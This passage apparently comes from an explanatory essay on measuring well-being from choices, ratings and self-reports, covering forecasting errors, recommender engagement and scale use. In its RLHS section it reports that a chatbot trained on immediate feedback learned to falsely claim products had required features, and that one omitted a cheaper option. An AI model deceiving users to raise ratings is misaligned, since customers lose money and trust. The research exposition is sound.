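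People with long experience can still make the error. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* cites a study in which long-term heroin addicts used real money to value a dose of a heroin substitute, to be received at a set time and in a set state. Addicts who were satiated when they answered offered significantly less than those who were deprived, although all of them knew craving well and were choosing for the same future situation. Comparing experienced addicts with one another therefore revealed an error that comparing them with novices might have missed.

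Experience can also create errors, because people may misremember why something felt as it did. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch illustrate this *attribution bias* with a diner who has a surprisingly good meal at a modest restaurant and may credit the food with pleasure that came partly from the surprise. They tested for the bias with two tasks, one more onerous than the other. Some participants got their task by chance, and others knew in advance which one they would face. When asked hours later, participants who had got the onerous task by chance were less willing to work again than those who had expected it. The disappointment was over by then and both groups had done the same task, so the difference probably came from what they remembered or had concluded about it.

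This is one of the few cases in which choices alone suggest a distorted memory. The inference is possible because the experimenters varied the participants' expectations, which could affect their memory of the task but not the task itself. But the choices show only that the groups' memories differ. It is a further assumption that the group that knew its task in advance remembered it accurately.

### Bets that give beliefs away

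Kőszegi and Rabin propose a general way to separate mistakes from preferences. An observer starts with an assumption that hardly anyone would dispute, for example that a person prefers more money to less and doesn't otherwise care how a coin lands. Under that assumption, the observer can infer the person's beliefs from her bets. If those beliefs differ from the true probabilities, the observer looks for a theory of the mistake that also applies elsewhere, then uses it to help interpret choices in which her preferences are less obvious.

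In their main example, a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads three times. She can have a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, or one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, and she chooses the second. Both offer an even chance of $120, but the second pays $5 less the other half of the time. An option that is worse in this way is *dominated*, and nobody who prefers more money to less and knows the coin is fair would choose it. After three tails, she makes the mirror-image mistake. If she has seen no flips, she chooses correctly. The simplest explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

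She then chooses between two gambles on fruit, again after three heads. She prefers the one that gives her 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to the one that gives her 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. A learner that assumed her beliefs were accurate would conclude that she wants less fruit. An observer who knows about her fallacy can see that she prefers oranges, because she expects tails and gave up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails. But the coin is fair, so the gamble she rejected offered the same chance of oranges and one more of them.

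The method extends to beliefs about one's own behaviour. A diner who will later choose between an appetizer and a full entree can bet on her choice by picking one dish that will earn her a small payment if she orders it. The payment must be too small to change what she orders. If she bets on the entree when she is hungry and on the appetizer when she is sated, but her later choice depends only on how hungry she is at the meal, she will keep losing bets. When the later choice is uncertain, people may also bet to motivate themselves. Someone who watches television three evenings out of four might bet on exercising to encourage herself to do it. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that they have found no way to elicit beliefs in such cases. But they see no self-control problem that would make the diner's current hunger affect which dish she wants to eat later, so her bets are hard to explain without an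 error.

The observer may not need to know who is hungry. Suppose a menu has 20 dishes and 5% of diners end up ordering each one. Beforehand, every diner names a dish and accepts a bet that pays her a dollar if she orders it and costs her a dollar if she doesn't. If their later orders are unrelated to the dishes they named, 19 out of 20 will lose. Their current tastes have made them too confident about their future tastes.

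Once an observer has found projection bias, they can correct for it by relying on the choices people make about their current state. A hungry person's choices show what food is worth to her when hungry, and a sated person's choices show what it is worth to her when sated. To compare the two, Kőszegi and Rabin express both in terms of something whose value doesn't change with hunger, such as retirement savings. If the woman with the snack would give up 10 units of savings for it when hungry and 4 when sated, it is better to give it to her when she is hungry, even if she can't foresee this. Kőszegi and Rabin recognise that choices about the current state aren't always the most reliable, since people may understand an impulse better when they aren't feeling it.

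These methods test forecasts of choice rather than forecasts of feeling. A bet on whether the walker books another beach holiday is easy to settle, but a bet on how much she enjoyed the beach can't be settled unless someone measures her enjoyment. A person whose memory is consistently wrong could therefore win every bet about her own behaviour. The cold-water students, for example, might have correctly bet that they would choose the longer trial again. Their error shows up instead in the choice itself, which was dominated if they cared only about pain.

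In *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin argue that conclusions about well-being always need assumptions that choices can't test, even when people are perfectly rational. This is their reply to the possible objection that assumptions of this kind introduce the observer's own views. For example, someone might be happier in a house with no sweets but never get rid of them because doing so would make her feel weak. Her choices would be the same as those of someone who simply likes having sweets around. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore focus on which assumptions are reasonable. Economists increasingly accept this approach, and Rees-Jones writes in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (2024) that its potential value no longer has to be taken on faith.

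### Making an option fail

Everyday choices may not give an observer the comparison it needs to detect a forecasting or memory error. In the repeated-choice model of Biechy and colleagues, passive observation cannot reveal a fixed distortion, but the observer can intervene by making an option fail. The observer then knows how that outcome really turned out, which it could not otherwise know.

The intervention targets the confirmation bias mentioned at the end of the previous section. A user with this bias registers every good outcome, but if her expected success rate is $\tilde\mu$, the probability that she registers a failure as a failure is at most

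$$C(1-\tilde\mu)^p,$$

where $C > 0$ and $p > 1$ set the strength of the bias. With $C = 1$ and $p = 2$, a user who expects an option to succeed 90% of the time registers at most 1% of its failures. Such a user can become trapped. Biechy and colleagues prove that, from some starting beliefs, there is a positive chance that she will choose a worse option forever. In one simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices.

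Suppose the observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user whose initial beliefs are equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure expects the option to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 failures, she expects it to succeed only 23% of the time and will probably leave. A strongly biased user perceives most or all of the failures as successes, so she becomes more confident and stays. In the simulations, 16 rounds were enough for an observer who began with even odds to identify the type of user about 95% of the time. The number of rounds guaranteed to be enough in the same setting was 260.

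The observer in that version also dictates which option the user takes. A gentler version waits for her to choose the option before making it fail, and stops once an unbiased user would have changed her mind. It took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced an average of 9.6 failures instead of 16.1.

The bias in the 16-round result was extreme. With the settings used, a user who expected 83% success would register about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked for considerably weaker biases, but when the bias was too weak, biased and unbiased users behaved too similarly for the test to tell them apart within 600 rounds. All of these users were simulated, and real people might leave because they were bored, annoyed or suspicious that someone was interfering.

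The test can fail completely when the distortion is fixed. Suppose a user perceives 80% of good outcomes as good but never mistakes a bad outcome for a good one. An option that succeeds 90% of the time seems to her to succeed 72% of the time, so she behaves like an unbiased user in a world where 72% is the true rate. Both users perceive a failure whenever the observer forces one and perceive success 72% of the time otherwise, so the observer can't tell them apart however many failures it forces.

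An observer has a better chance of detecting a fixed distortion that sometimes makes bad outcomes look good. After ten terrible parties, the user in the previous section who remembers 70% of bad parties as good would remember about seven of them as good, whereas a user with an accurate memory would remember none that way. Her later choices should therefore differ from the accurate user's, although Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would identify such distortions.

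Ten terrible parties would be a lot to put someone through for that information. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for real use, since people would become frustrated, lose trust or give up. An unbiased user is harmed most, because she notices every failure and gains nothing from the test. Biechy and colleagues say observers should never fabricate outcomes, and they recommend tests with consent, low stakes and evidence the user can check. A small bet about her own future choices would harm her much less, and observers could also use natural changes in the weather.

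A successful test may also harm the user, depending on who runs it. In *Steering Fallible Consumers*, Kőszegi, Heidhues and Köster analyse online intermediaries that direct people towards products they are likely to buy. When the intermediary has good information about a consumer's mistakes, steering typically harms her, sometimes severely. For example, a machine that has learned that hungry customers over-order could help them by delaying their orders until after lunch, or exploit them by advertising just before lunch.

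### Errors that never vary

All of these methods need an error that is larger in some choices than in others, or one that leads to a choice nobody could justify. Suppose the walker overestimates every beach holiday by 3 units, in January and in July, whether she is tired or rested. She remembers the sunsets but not the sunburn, so she still makes the same error after ten beach holidays. Her plans match her later choices, and she wins her bets about what she will book. Comparing her choices across seasons would give an $\alpha$ of zero. A learner that took consistency as a sign of accuracy would treat her choices about beaches as her most accurate.

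## Does it matter whether people are asked before or after the outcome?

Someone who buys a television on a chatbot's advice could rate the advice right after the conversation or after taking the television home. An immediate rating depends on predicted utility (P), because she can only judge how well she expects the purchase to turn out, while a later one can take the outcome into account. Developers who train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mostly collect immediate ratings.

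When the walker overestimates a beach holiday, the error is her own, but a chatbot's customer bases much of her forecast on what the chatbot has told her. Training then rewards the chatbot for her ratings. If the chatbot exaggerates a product's good points, both her forecast and her rating go up, although the product is no better. Training on such ratings can therefore teach a chatbot to raise P without raising experienced utility (E).

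### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define two values that an evaluator's feedback might reflect. Let $s$ be the true situation, such as which features each television has, and let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. Write $\mathrm{EU}(s,z)$ for the utility she can expect if the situation is $s$ and she acts on $z$. Utility here means a discounted sum of rewards over the period after the conversation. The *foresight value* averages over the customer's own beliefs, $b(s \mid z)$:

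$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)].$$

The *hindsight value* averages over the beliefs of a separate *world model*, a system that predicts what will happen:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)].$$

The conversation affects both values because it influences what she buys. But only the foresight value depends on what the conversation led her to believe about the product. Developers can keep the world model's beliefs, $w$, independent of the chatbot's claims by leaving the conversation out of the model's input.

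Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A television with 8K is worth 1 to her, one without it is worth -1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The only television in stock lacks 8K. If the chatbot falsely says that it has 8K, she becomes 95% sure that it does and buys it. The foresight value is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.90$, but the hindsight value is -1. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and both values are 0. Under the softmax rule with $b = 1$, an evaluator who compares the two conversations prefers the dishonest one 71% of the time before the outcome and 27% of the time after it.

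A world model can be wrong too. If it mistakenly predicts that the television has 8K, training will reward the false claim. But the chatbot can't get a better score by persuading the customer, since nothing it tells her changes the world model's prediction.

### Training on simulated outcomes

Collecting feedback by letting people make bad purchases would be slow and unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes. Their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), works as follows in an online shop.

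1. The researchers generate three products, each with a price and eight features, and give the customer a feature that she must have. The chatbot can see the full list of features, but the customer has to ask.
2. A large language model plays the customer. It talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides in each whether to buy a product and which one.
3. The world model, which is the same language model, simulates what happens next, for instance that the television turns out to lack 8K.
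4. The simulated customer says which shop gave the more satisfactory service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons. They either fit a reward model first, as in standard RLHF, or train the chatbot on the comparisons directly.

The RLHF version used for comparison leaves out the third step. In both versions, an AI judge replaces human evaluators. As a check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios. The AI judge preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time.

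In one set of simulations, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was -0.71. It had learned to claim that products met the requirement when they didn't. Training with hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 with a much smaller world model, which predicted outcomes less accurately.

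### Ratings from real people

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained by RLHF and ten used one trained by RLHS. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate was based on these choices.

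| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| "True utility" | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either. The ratings diverged once buyers knew what they had bought. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility among people who used the RLHS chatbot, but not among those who used the RLHF one. How well immediate ratings indicate true utility therefore depends on whether the chatbot has been honest.

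The study calculates "true utility" from what someone buys and the price they pay, so it is not E. It is 0 for someone who buys nothing and -1 for someone whose purchase lacks the required feature. For anyone else, it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. If a customer needs an 8K television and pays $1,860 when the cheapest one costs $1,438, her true utility is 0.77, however much she enjoys it. The researchers also assigned the requirements, and participants typically finished in about five minutes without taking anything home. The study is good evidence that RLHS reduces misleading advice about facts that can be checked, but it didn't measure whether anyone enjoyed a purchase.

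### What hindsight can miss

People can only take account of outcomes they learn about. In one of the paper's examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but a chatbot trained with limited hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and got what she needed. She never learned about the cheaper machine, so she had no reason to rate the chatbot lower for hiding it. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals everything about all the options, but real customers rarely find out that much. People in the human study who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they couldn't discover that they had missed a good product.

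More time should help if the outcome takes a while to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference in utility between two outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. With enough hindsight, a softmax evaluator's choices come as close as one likes to those she would make after seeing everything.

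This guarantee assumes that the evaluator correctly adds up the rewards she has seen. The evidence for duration neglect suggests that people probably don't, however long a researcher waits before asking them. Asking after the outcome replaces P with remembered utility (M), which removes errors about facts that were unknown at the time of the forecast but adds errors of memory. For the television, this is clearly an improvement, since the customer is unlikely to forget that it lacks 8K. For a holiday or a medical procedure, the memory could be as misleading as the forecast.

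We also can't learn much about a chatbot from a user's regret without knowing what caused it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, counts regret only when users connect it to something they did because of the AI's guidance. Someone who writes "why do I keep doing this" may instead be talking to the chatbot about an old habit. The study also excludes regret about factual errors, which were the main cause of regret in the shopping study, so regret rates from the two studies would measure different things.

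### Remembering the comic but not the rating

In the shopping study, people rated a single event minutes after it happened. A recommender system may need data on how someone felt about dozens of items. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), participants read 50 comic strips from five series and rated their enjoyment of each from 1 to 9 straight after reading it. Some chose the series themselves, some followed a fixed order, and others had the series chosen by an algorithm. The analysis covered 316 people who passed attention checks.

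At the end, within about half an hour of starting, participants saw three comics and said whether they had read them. They then saw three that they had read and said whether they had rated each at 5 or above. Depending on the group, they were right about what they had read 90–93% of the time, but right about their ratings only 58–77% of the time. Even those lower figures may overstate how well they remembered their ratings. The average rating was above 6, so most comics probably scored at least 5, and someone who always answered yes would have been right more than half the time.

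The table compares four of the seven groups. Because everyone read 50 comics, the total of their ratings is a rough measure of E for the session. The last column gives the percentage who said afterwards that the sequence had captured their preferences well.

| How the comics were chosen | Total enjoyment (out of 450) | Satisfied in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Try every series, then stay with the favourite | 324.5 | 76.9% |
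| Readers chose for themselves | 319.4 | 81.1% |
| Usually the favourite so far, sometimes a random series | 307.6 | 80.5% |
| Ten of one series, then ten of the next | 301.6 | 63.2% |

The group with the highest total was not the most satisfied in hindsight, and the group with the second-lowest total was nearly the most satisfied. Liu and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory. The groups had 38 to 74 members, and totals varied far more within groups than between them. The hindsight question also covered how well the comics fitted people's preferences, which someone could answer without thinking about enjoyment. The results are a reason not to substitute a final survey for ratings along the way, but we can't tell from them how much the two usually differ.

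In the main experiment, enjoyment itself depended on order. Two groups read the same comics, one rotating through the five series and the other finishing each series before starting the next. Rotation raised the average rating of the liberal political cartoons by 0.57 points. It raised ratings by 1.48 points among people who didn't read comics every day but lowered them by 0.66 points among daily readers. Even an accurate record of how someone felt about a comic can therefore be a poor predictor of how she will feel about the next one in the series.

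### When longer sessions mean less

Most recommender systems rely on engagement, such as clicks and watch time, because it is plentiful. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that this favours people's quick reactions over their considered judgments, because quick reactions are more frequent and easier to predict. Engagement is evidence about decision utility (D) in the moment. Several researchers have tried to split it into an impulsive part and a part that reflects what the user would want on reflection.

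In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. In their model, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2" share control of the user. After each item, system 2 still wants to continue with probability $q$. Otherwise, it gets nothing from further items. With probability $p$, an item appeals to system 1, and the user goes on to the next one whether or not system 2 wants it.

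If the user finds the platform worth visiting at all, these assumptions give an average session length of

$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term counts the items that system 2 wanted, and the second counts those watched on impulse afterwards. Suppose each wanted item is worth 2, and watching any item takes time that would have been worth 1 elsewhere.

| | $q$ | $p$ | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net utility |
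|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More compulsive videos | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More worthwhile videos | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 6 items to 9, but one leaves the user worse off and the other better off. A platform that measured only average length would count them as equally successful. If it kept making the videos more compulsive until $p$ passed $5/6$, net utility would fall below zero and system 2 would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit. They treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, an assumption about whose judgment counts that the platform could not learn from sessions.

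### Learning from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when people come back instead of how long they stay. Each past session temporarily raises the rate at which a user returns. At time $t$, that rate is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left[\alpha_1(t')\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + \alpha_2(t')\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is a base rate and $t'$ is the time of an earlier session. The first term in the brackets is an impulsive pull and the second comes from utility. The model assumes that the impulsive pull fades faster, so $\beta_1 > \beta_2$. If $\beta_1$ is 1 per day and $\beta_2$ is 0.1 per day, about 0.1% of the impulsive pull remains after a week, compared with 50% of the pull from utility. People who return after a long gap therefore mostly return for the utility.

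Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, both parts can be identified from the timing of visits, which lets a platform recommend items that bring people back for the slower reason. The proof also requires the platform to know the features of each item, and the experiments used only synthetic data generated by the model.

The label "utility" depends entirely on the assumption about speed. The model leaves out long-term addiction, in which someone might keep returning however the visits feel. A learner that applied the model to an addicted user could mistake compulsion for lasting benefit. It could also underestimate the benefit of a job site whose users find work in a week and never need it again. Even for ordinary users, the decision to return probably depends on M, as it seems to have done for the colonoscopy patients.

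### Comparing ratings with choices

Ratings can provide a second source of information about the same items. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, suppose that every item has some *enrichment* $u$, meaning whatever the user really wants from it, and some *temptation* $v$, meaning its immediate pull. Choices and later ratings mix these in different proportions:

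$$c = \lambda_C u + (1-\lambda_C)v, \qquad f = \lambda_F u + (1-\lambda_F)v.$$

The crucial assumption is that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it ($\lambda_F > \lambda_C$). Suppose a cat video scores 5 in choices and 3 in ratings, while a documentary scores 3 in choices and 5 in ratings. If $\lambda_C = 0.25$ and $\lambda_F = 0.75$, solving the equations gives the cat video an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 6, and the documentary an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 2.

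If the two weights were exchanged, the same scores would make the cat video the enriching one. The choices and ratings don't rule this out, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that people are more thoughtful when they give ratings. That is plausible, but a thoughtful rating can still be based on a distorted memory. If a dull film with a wonderful ending gets high ratings, the method will treat the effect of the ending as enrichment.

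People may ignore enriching recommendations, so knowing which items are enriching isn't enough to decide what to recommend. One of the paper's researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight. Anwar and colleagues weigh an item's enrichment by the chance that the user will choose it. Suppose a documentary is worth 6 to a user but she would watch it only 20% of the time, a popular science show is worth 4 and she would watch it 80% of the time, and whatever she would do otherwise is worth 1. Recommending the documentary yields 2.0 on average, and recommending the science show yields 3.4.

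This strategy beat recommendations based on ratings or clicks alone in a test with real film ratings from MovieLens. But the data didn't record which films people had chosen from, so the researchers simulated those options. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, and they tested the strategy on users who behaved as their model predicts. The test shows that the method can work if the model is right, but not whether real viewers would be better off.

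### Surveys on working platforms

Some field evidence comes from platforms that ask users directly. Anwar and colleagues describe a Twitter study by Milli and colleagues in which people were more satisfied and had fewer negative emotions after seeing political posts selected by stated preferences, such as whom they had chosen to follow, than after seeing posts selected for engagement.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that was trained partly on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond, so the company gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. The system learns from these answers through a separate set of parameters so that the far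 more numerous clicks don't outweigh them.

In a seven-day randomised test in two settings, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and the share of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time also rose by about half a percent in both. The gains in satisfaction are small, and the system had learned to predict answers to the same question used to measure them. To check the survey, the company showed that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual with the video. This makes the answers more credible, but the survey is most useful when answers and engagement disagree, as when people watch a video to the end and regret watching it.

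Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction from a similar approach. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), users rated on a five-point scale how well a video matched their interests. Someone interested in politics could therefore give the highest rating to a video that made her miserable.

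Both companies ask while people are using the app, and Kuaishou asks while the video is still playing, so their results don't show whether people would give the same answers the next day. Surveying people later means getting them to come back and respond, which is difficult even for researchers. The team behind a live news recommender considers surveys essential for learning about readers who rarely click, but is looking into whether it will have to offer them incentives to respond (*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, 2025).

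How long after the outcome people are asked could also change their answers. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), which tries to predict which social media sessions people will regret, describes regret as a comparison between what someone got and what she could have had. It cites evidence that people at first regret what they did more than what they didn't do, but that regret about what they didn't do builds up over the years. The evening after a hard climb, the walker might regret setting out, but ten years later she might be more likely to regret the mountains she never tried.

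## What do reports of feeling and bodily signals add to choice data?

The patient with two toasters forgets each shock by the next morning, but he could describe it while it hurts. If someone asked him at every breakfast how he felt, he would report feeling worse on the days he used the left-hand toaster. A learner could then detect a difference in experienced utility (E) that it could not detect from his choices alone, even over ten thousand breakfasts.

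Reports could also show whether the walker enjoys the climb to the mountain hut or only puts up with it for the evening that follows. Her choices can't show this, but a few answers collected on the path and at the hut probably would. Kahneman and colleagues think researchers can measure instant utility from such reports or from physiological signals. But a report depends on how the person uses the scale, and bodily signals respond to many things besides pleasure.

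### From a feeling to a number

A simple model of a report is

$$R_t = a + c\,u_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $R_t$ is the number someone gives at time $t$ and $u_t$ is her instant utility. The offset $a$ is the number she gives to a neutral moment, and the scale $c$, which is positive, is how many points she uses for one unit of feeling. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ averages out over many reports. The difference between her average reports for activities A and B is then

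$$\bar R_A - \bar R_B = c\,(\bar u_A - \bar u_B).$$

The offset cancels, so the sign of the difference shows which activity felt better on average. This requires a stable scale, with $a$ and $c$ the same during both activities. Kahneman and colleagues assume this but expect it to fail for radically different situations, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

To compare activities of different lengths, a researcher also needs to know the neutral point. An activity of length $T$ has

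$$E = \frac{T(\bar R - a)}{c}.$$

Suppose A lasts two hours with an average report of 5.0, B lasts one hour with an average report of 6.5, and $c = 1$. If the person rates a neutral moment 2, so that $a = 2$, A totals 6 and B totals 4.5. If she rates it 4, A totals 2 and B totals 2.5. With the same reports, A ranks higher if $a$ is below 3.5 and B ranks higher if $a$ is above 3.5.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that people can recognise a neutral moment, much as they can recognise water that feels neither hot nor cold. If someone puts one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, both hands eventually feel neutral, so different temperatures can produce the same neutral feeling. A researcher still has to ask which number a person gives that feeling, because it may not be the midpoint of the scale.

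The reports must also be a fair sample of the activity. Suppose half the moments of a walk deserve an 8 and half a 4, so the true average is 6. If the walker answers 90% of prompts during the good moments and 30% during the bad ones, her average report is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 4}{0.9 + 0.3} = 7.$$

More prompts wouldn't correct this error, because she would skip them in the same pattern.

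If all three conditions hold, reports determine E up to the choice of unit. To find the gap between predicted utility (P) and E, the researcher also needs a forecast on the same scale. A person who predicts an average of 7 and then reports an average of 5 has overestimated her enjoyment by $2/c$ per unit of time. But if she uses the scale differently when imagining an activity than when doing it, the gap could appear even if her forecast was right.

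### Asking at the right moment

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record the height of a person's pleasure, so that the area under the curve would give the total pleasure. The sliding knob in the film study and the dial in the cold-water experiment come close to such a machine, but they suit short episodes in which people have little else to do. To study ordinary life, researchers use *experience sampling*, in which a beeper or phone prompts people at various times to record how they feel. The four-week study of happiness in Germany and Poland used this method.

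Prompts can disrupt activities that need concentration. Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) explain in *PREFAB* that researchers studying games or training therefore often wait until the end and have people rate their feelings while watching a recording. This roughly doubles the time required and introduces errors of memory. Kahneman and colleagues found that reporting feelings during an episode has little or no effect on how people evaluate it afterwards. This suggests that reporting doesn't much distort remembered utility (M), but it could still change how people feel at the time.

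Other people can sometimes do the rating. In the Toronto colonoscopy study, an observer's estimates of pain predicted patients' later evaluations (r = .71), and physicians' overall ratings of discomfort agreed fairly well with patients' own (r = .67). These correlations compare different patients, so they would have been weaker if each patient had used the scale completely differently. However, the .71 correlation is based on the peak and end of the observer's estimates, and the patients' evaluations measure M. An observer could therefore predict those evaluations well while misjudging most of the other minutes.

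When researchers can ask only afterwards, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long the episode lasted and how it felt on average. Multiplying the answers gives an estimated total, which would be -60 for a patient who remembers 20 minutes at an average of -3. This estimate accounts for duration even if the patient would neglect it in an overall rating.

### One person's 70 and another's 80

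A machine that serves many people may have to compare their reports, even though each person's answers have a different offset and scale. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, point out that well-being reports alone can't reveal these differences. A low answer could come from a bad mood or from a habit of giving low numbers. So they add *calibration questions*, which should have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a grey circle is on a scale from 0 to 100.

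Suppose the average person rates a pale circle at 30 and a dark one at 70, while the walker rates them at 40 and 72. She uses 32 points where others use 40, so her scale is 0.8 times theirs, and her offset is $40 - 0.8 \times 30 = 16$. If she rates her happiness at 64, the average person who felt the same would say

$$\frac{64 - 16}{0.8} = 60.$$

The calculation assumes that she rates happiness in the same way as she rates circles.

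Among 3,358 online workers, those who gave higher numbers to visual questions such as this one also rated their own lives slightly higher (r = .12). The correlation was .39 for calibration questions that described a situation in words, but people may have filled in missing details from their own lives. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all kinds of question. After they adjusted for it and for random errors in people's answers, the variance in well-being between people fell by more than half.

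Scale use can also change over time. Over a median of seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation in people's scales persisted, but only about 50% of the variation in their offsets did. A learner that compared a person's reports from March and May might mistake a change in offset for a change in happiness. The questions were about the past year, so the results may differ for reports of momentary feelings. A machine that serves one person would also face the problem that individual estimates based on only a few calibration questions are biased and noisy. For this reason, Benjamin and colleagues use their method to adjust statistics for groups.

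The model also assumes that going from 4 to 5 reflects the same change in feeling as going from 8 to 9. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) tested how much this matters by re-estimating more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers. Experiments suggested that people depart only mildly from equal steps. Departures of this size rarely changed whether something appeared to raise or lower well-being, but they made estimates of relative size unreliable. A learner could therefore use the reports to conclude that a quiet office and a short commute both make someone happier, but not to calculate how many minutes of commuting the quiet office is worth. In a pilot study of these problems, the Happier Lives Institute attributes the remaining doubts largely to a lack of research on how people arrive at their answers.

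### Choosing A and enjoying B

Suppose the walker spends most free Saturdays helping her sister renovate a house (A), although she could go out with a walking club (B). Her momentary reports of feeling average 5.0 at the house and 6.5 on walks. A learner trained only on her choices would score A higher, while one trained only on her reports would score B higher.

She may be making a forecasting error. Perhaps she remembers the evening they finished the kitchen and forgets the weeks of sanding, so she expects to enjoy the house more than she does. Or she may know that she would enjoy a walk more but want to help her sister. In that case her decision utility (D) includes an aim other than enjoyment, and she is making no mistake.

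She may also enjoy the house more and rate it lower only because her use of the scale has changed. *Shifts in subjective well-being scales* describes someone who discovers that life can be far better than she had thought, and so changes her rating from 8 out of 10 to 8 out of 50 without feeling any worse. The walker's scale could have shifted in the same way, but by less. Suppose she reported on the walks in spring and on the house in autumn, after a magnificent summer in the Alps. She calls a neutral moment 3 throughout, but $c$ has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Her instant utility was therefore $(6.5 - 3)/1 = 3.5$ on the walks and $(5.0 - 3)/0.5 = 4$ at the house.

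The table shows what each explanation predicts if she now makes forecasts for both activities, tries both in the same month, and hears that her sister has found other help. The forecasts of 7 and 6 are invented.

| Explanation | Forecasts for A and B | New reports for A and B | If her sister finds other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting error | 7 and 6 | 5.0 and 6.5 | Still prefers the house |
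| Another aim | 5.0 and 6.5 | 5.0 and 6.5 | Goes walking |
| Change of scale | 5.0 and about 4.8 | 5.0 and about 4.8 | Still prefers the house |

Forecasts alone would not distinguish a forecasting error from a change of scale, because in both cases she predicts that she will enjoy the house more. New reports from the same month would distinguish the two, because she would give them all on the same scale. Calibration questions in spring and autumn could also have revealed a change of scale.

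The researcher could also show her the reports. They give her a reason to change her plans if she has been making a forecasting error, but she already knows what they show if she is going for her sister's sake. Merely collecting the reports might improve her forecasts, since people forecast better in the experiments where they had to stop and ask themselves how they felt.

### Choosing against one's own forecast

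People sometimes choose an option that they expect to make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people hypothetical decisions and asked which option they would choose and which would bring them more happiness or life satisfaction. Most people answered both questions, and the rest answered only one. One decision was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed 6 hours.

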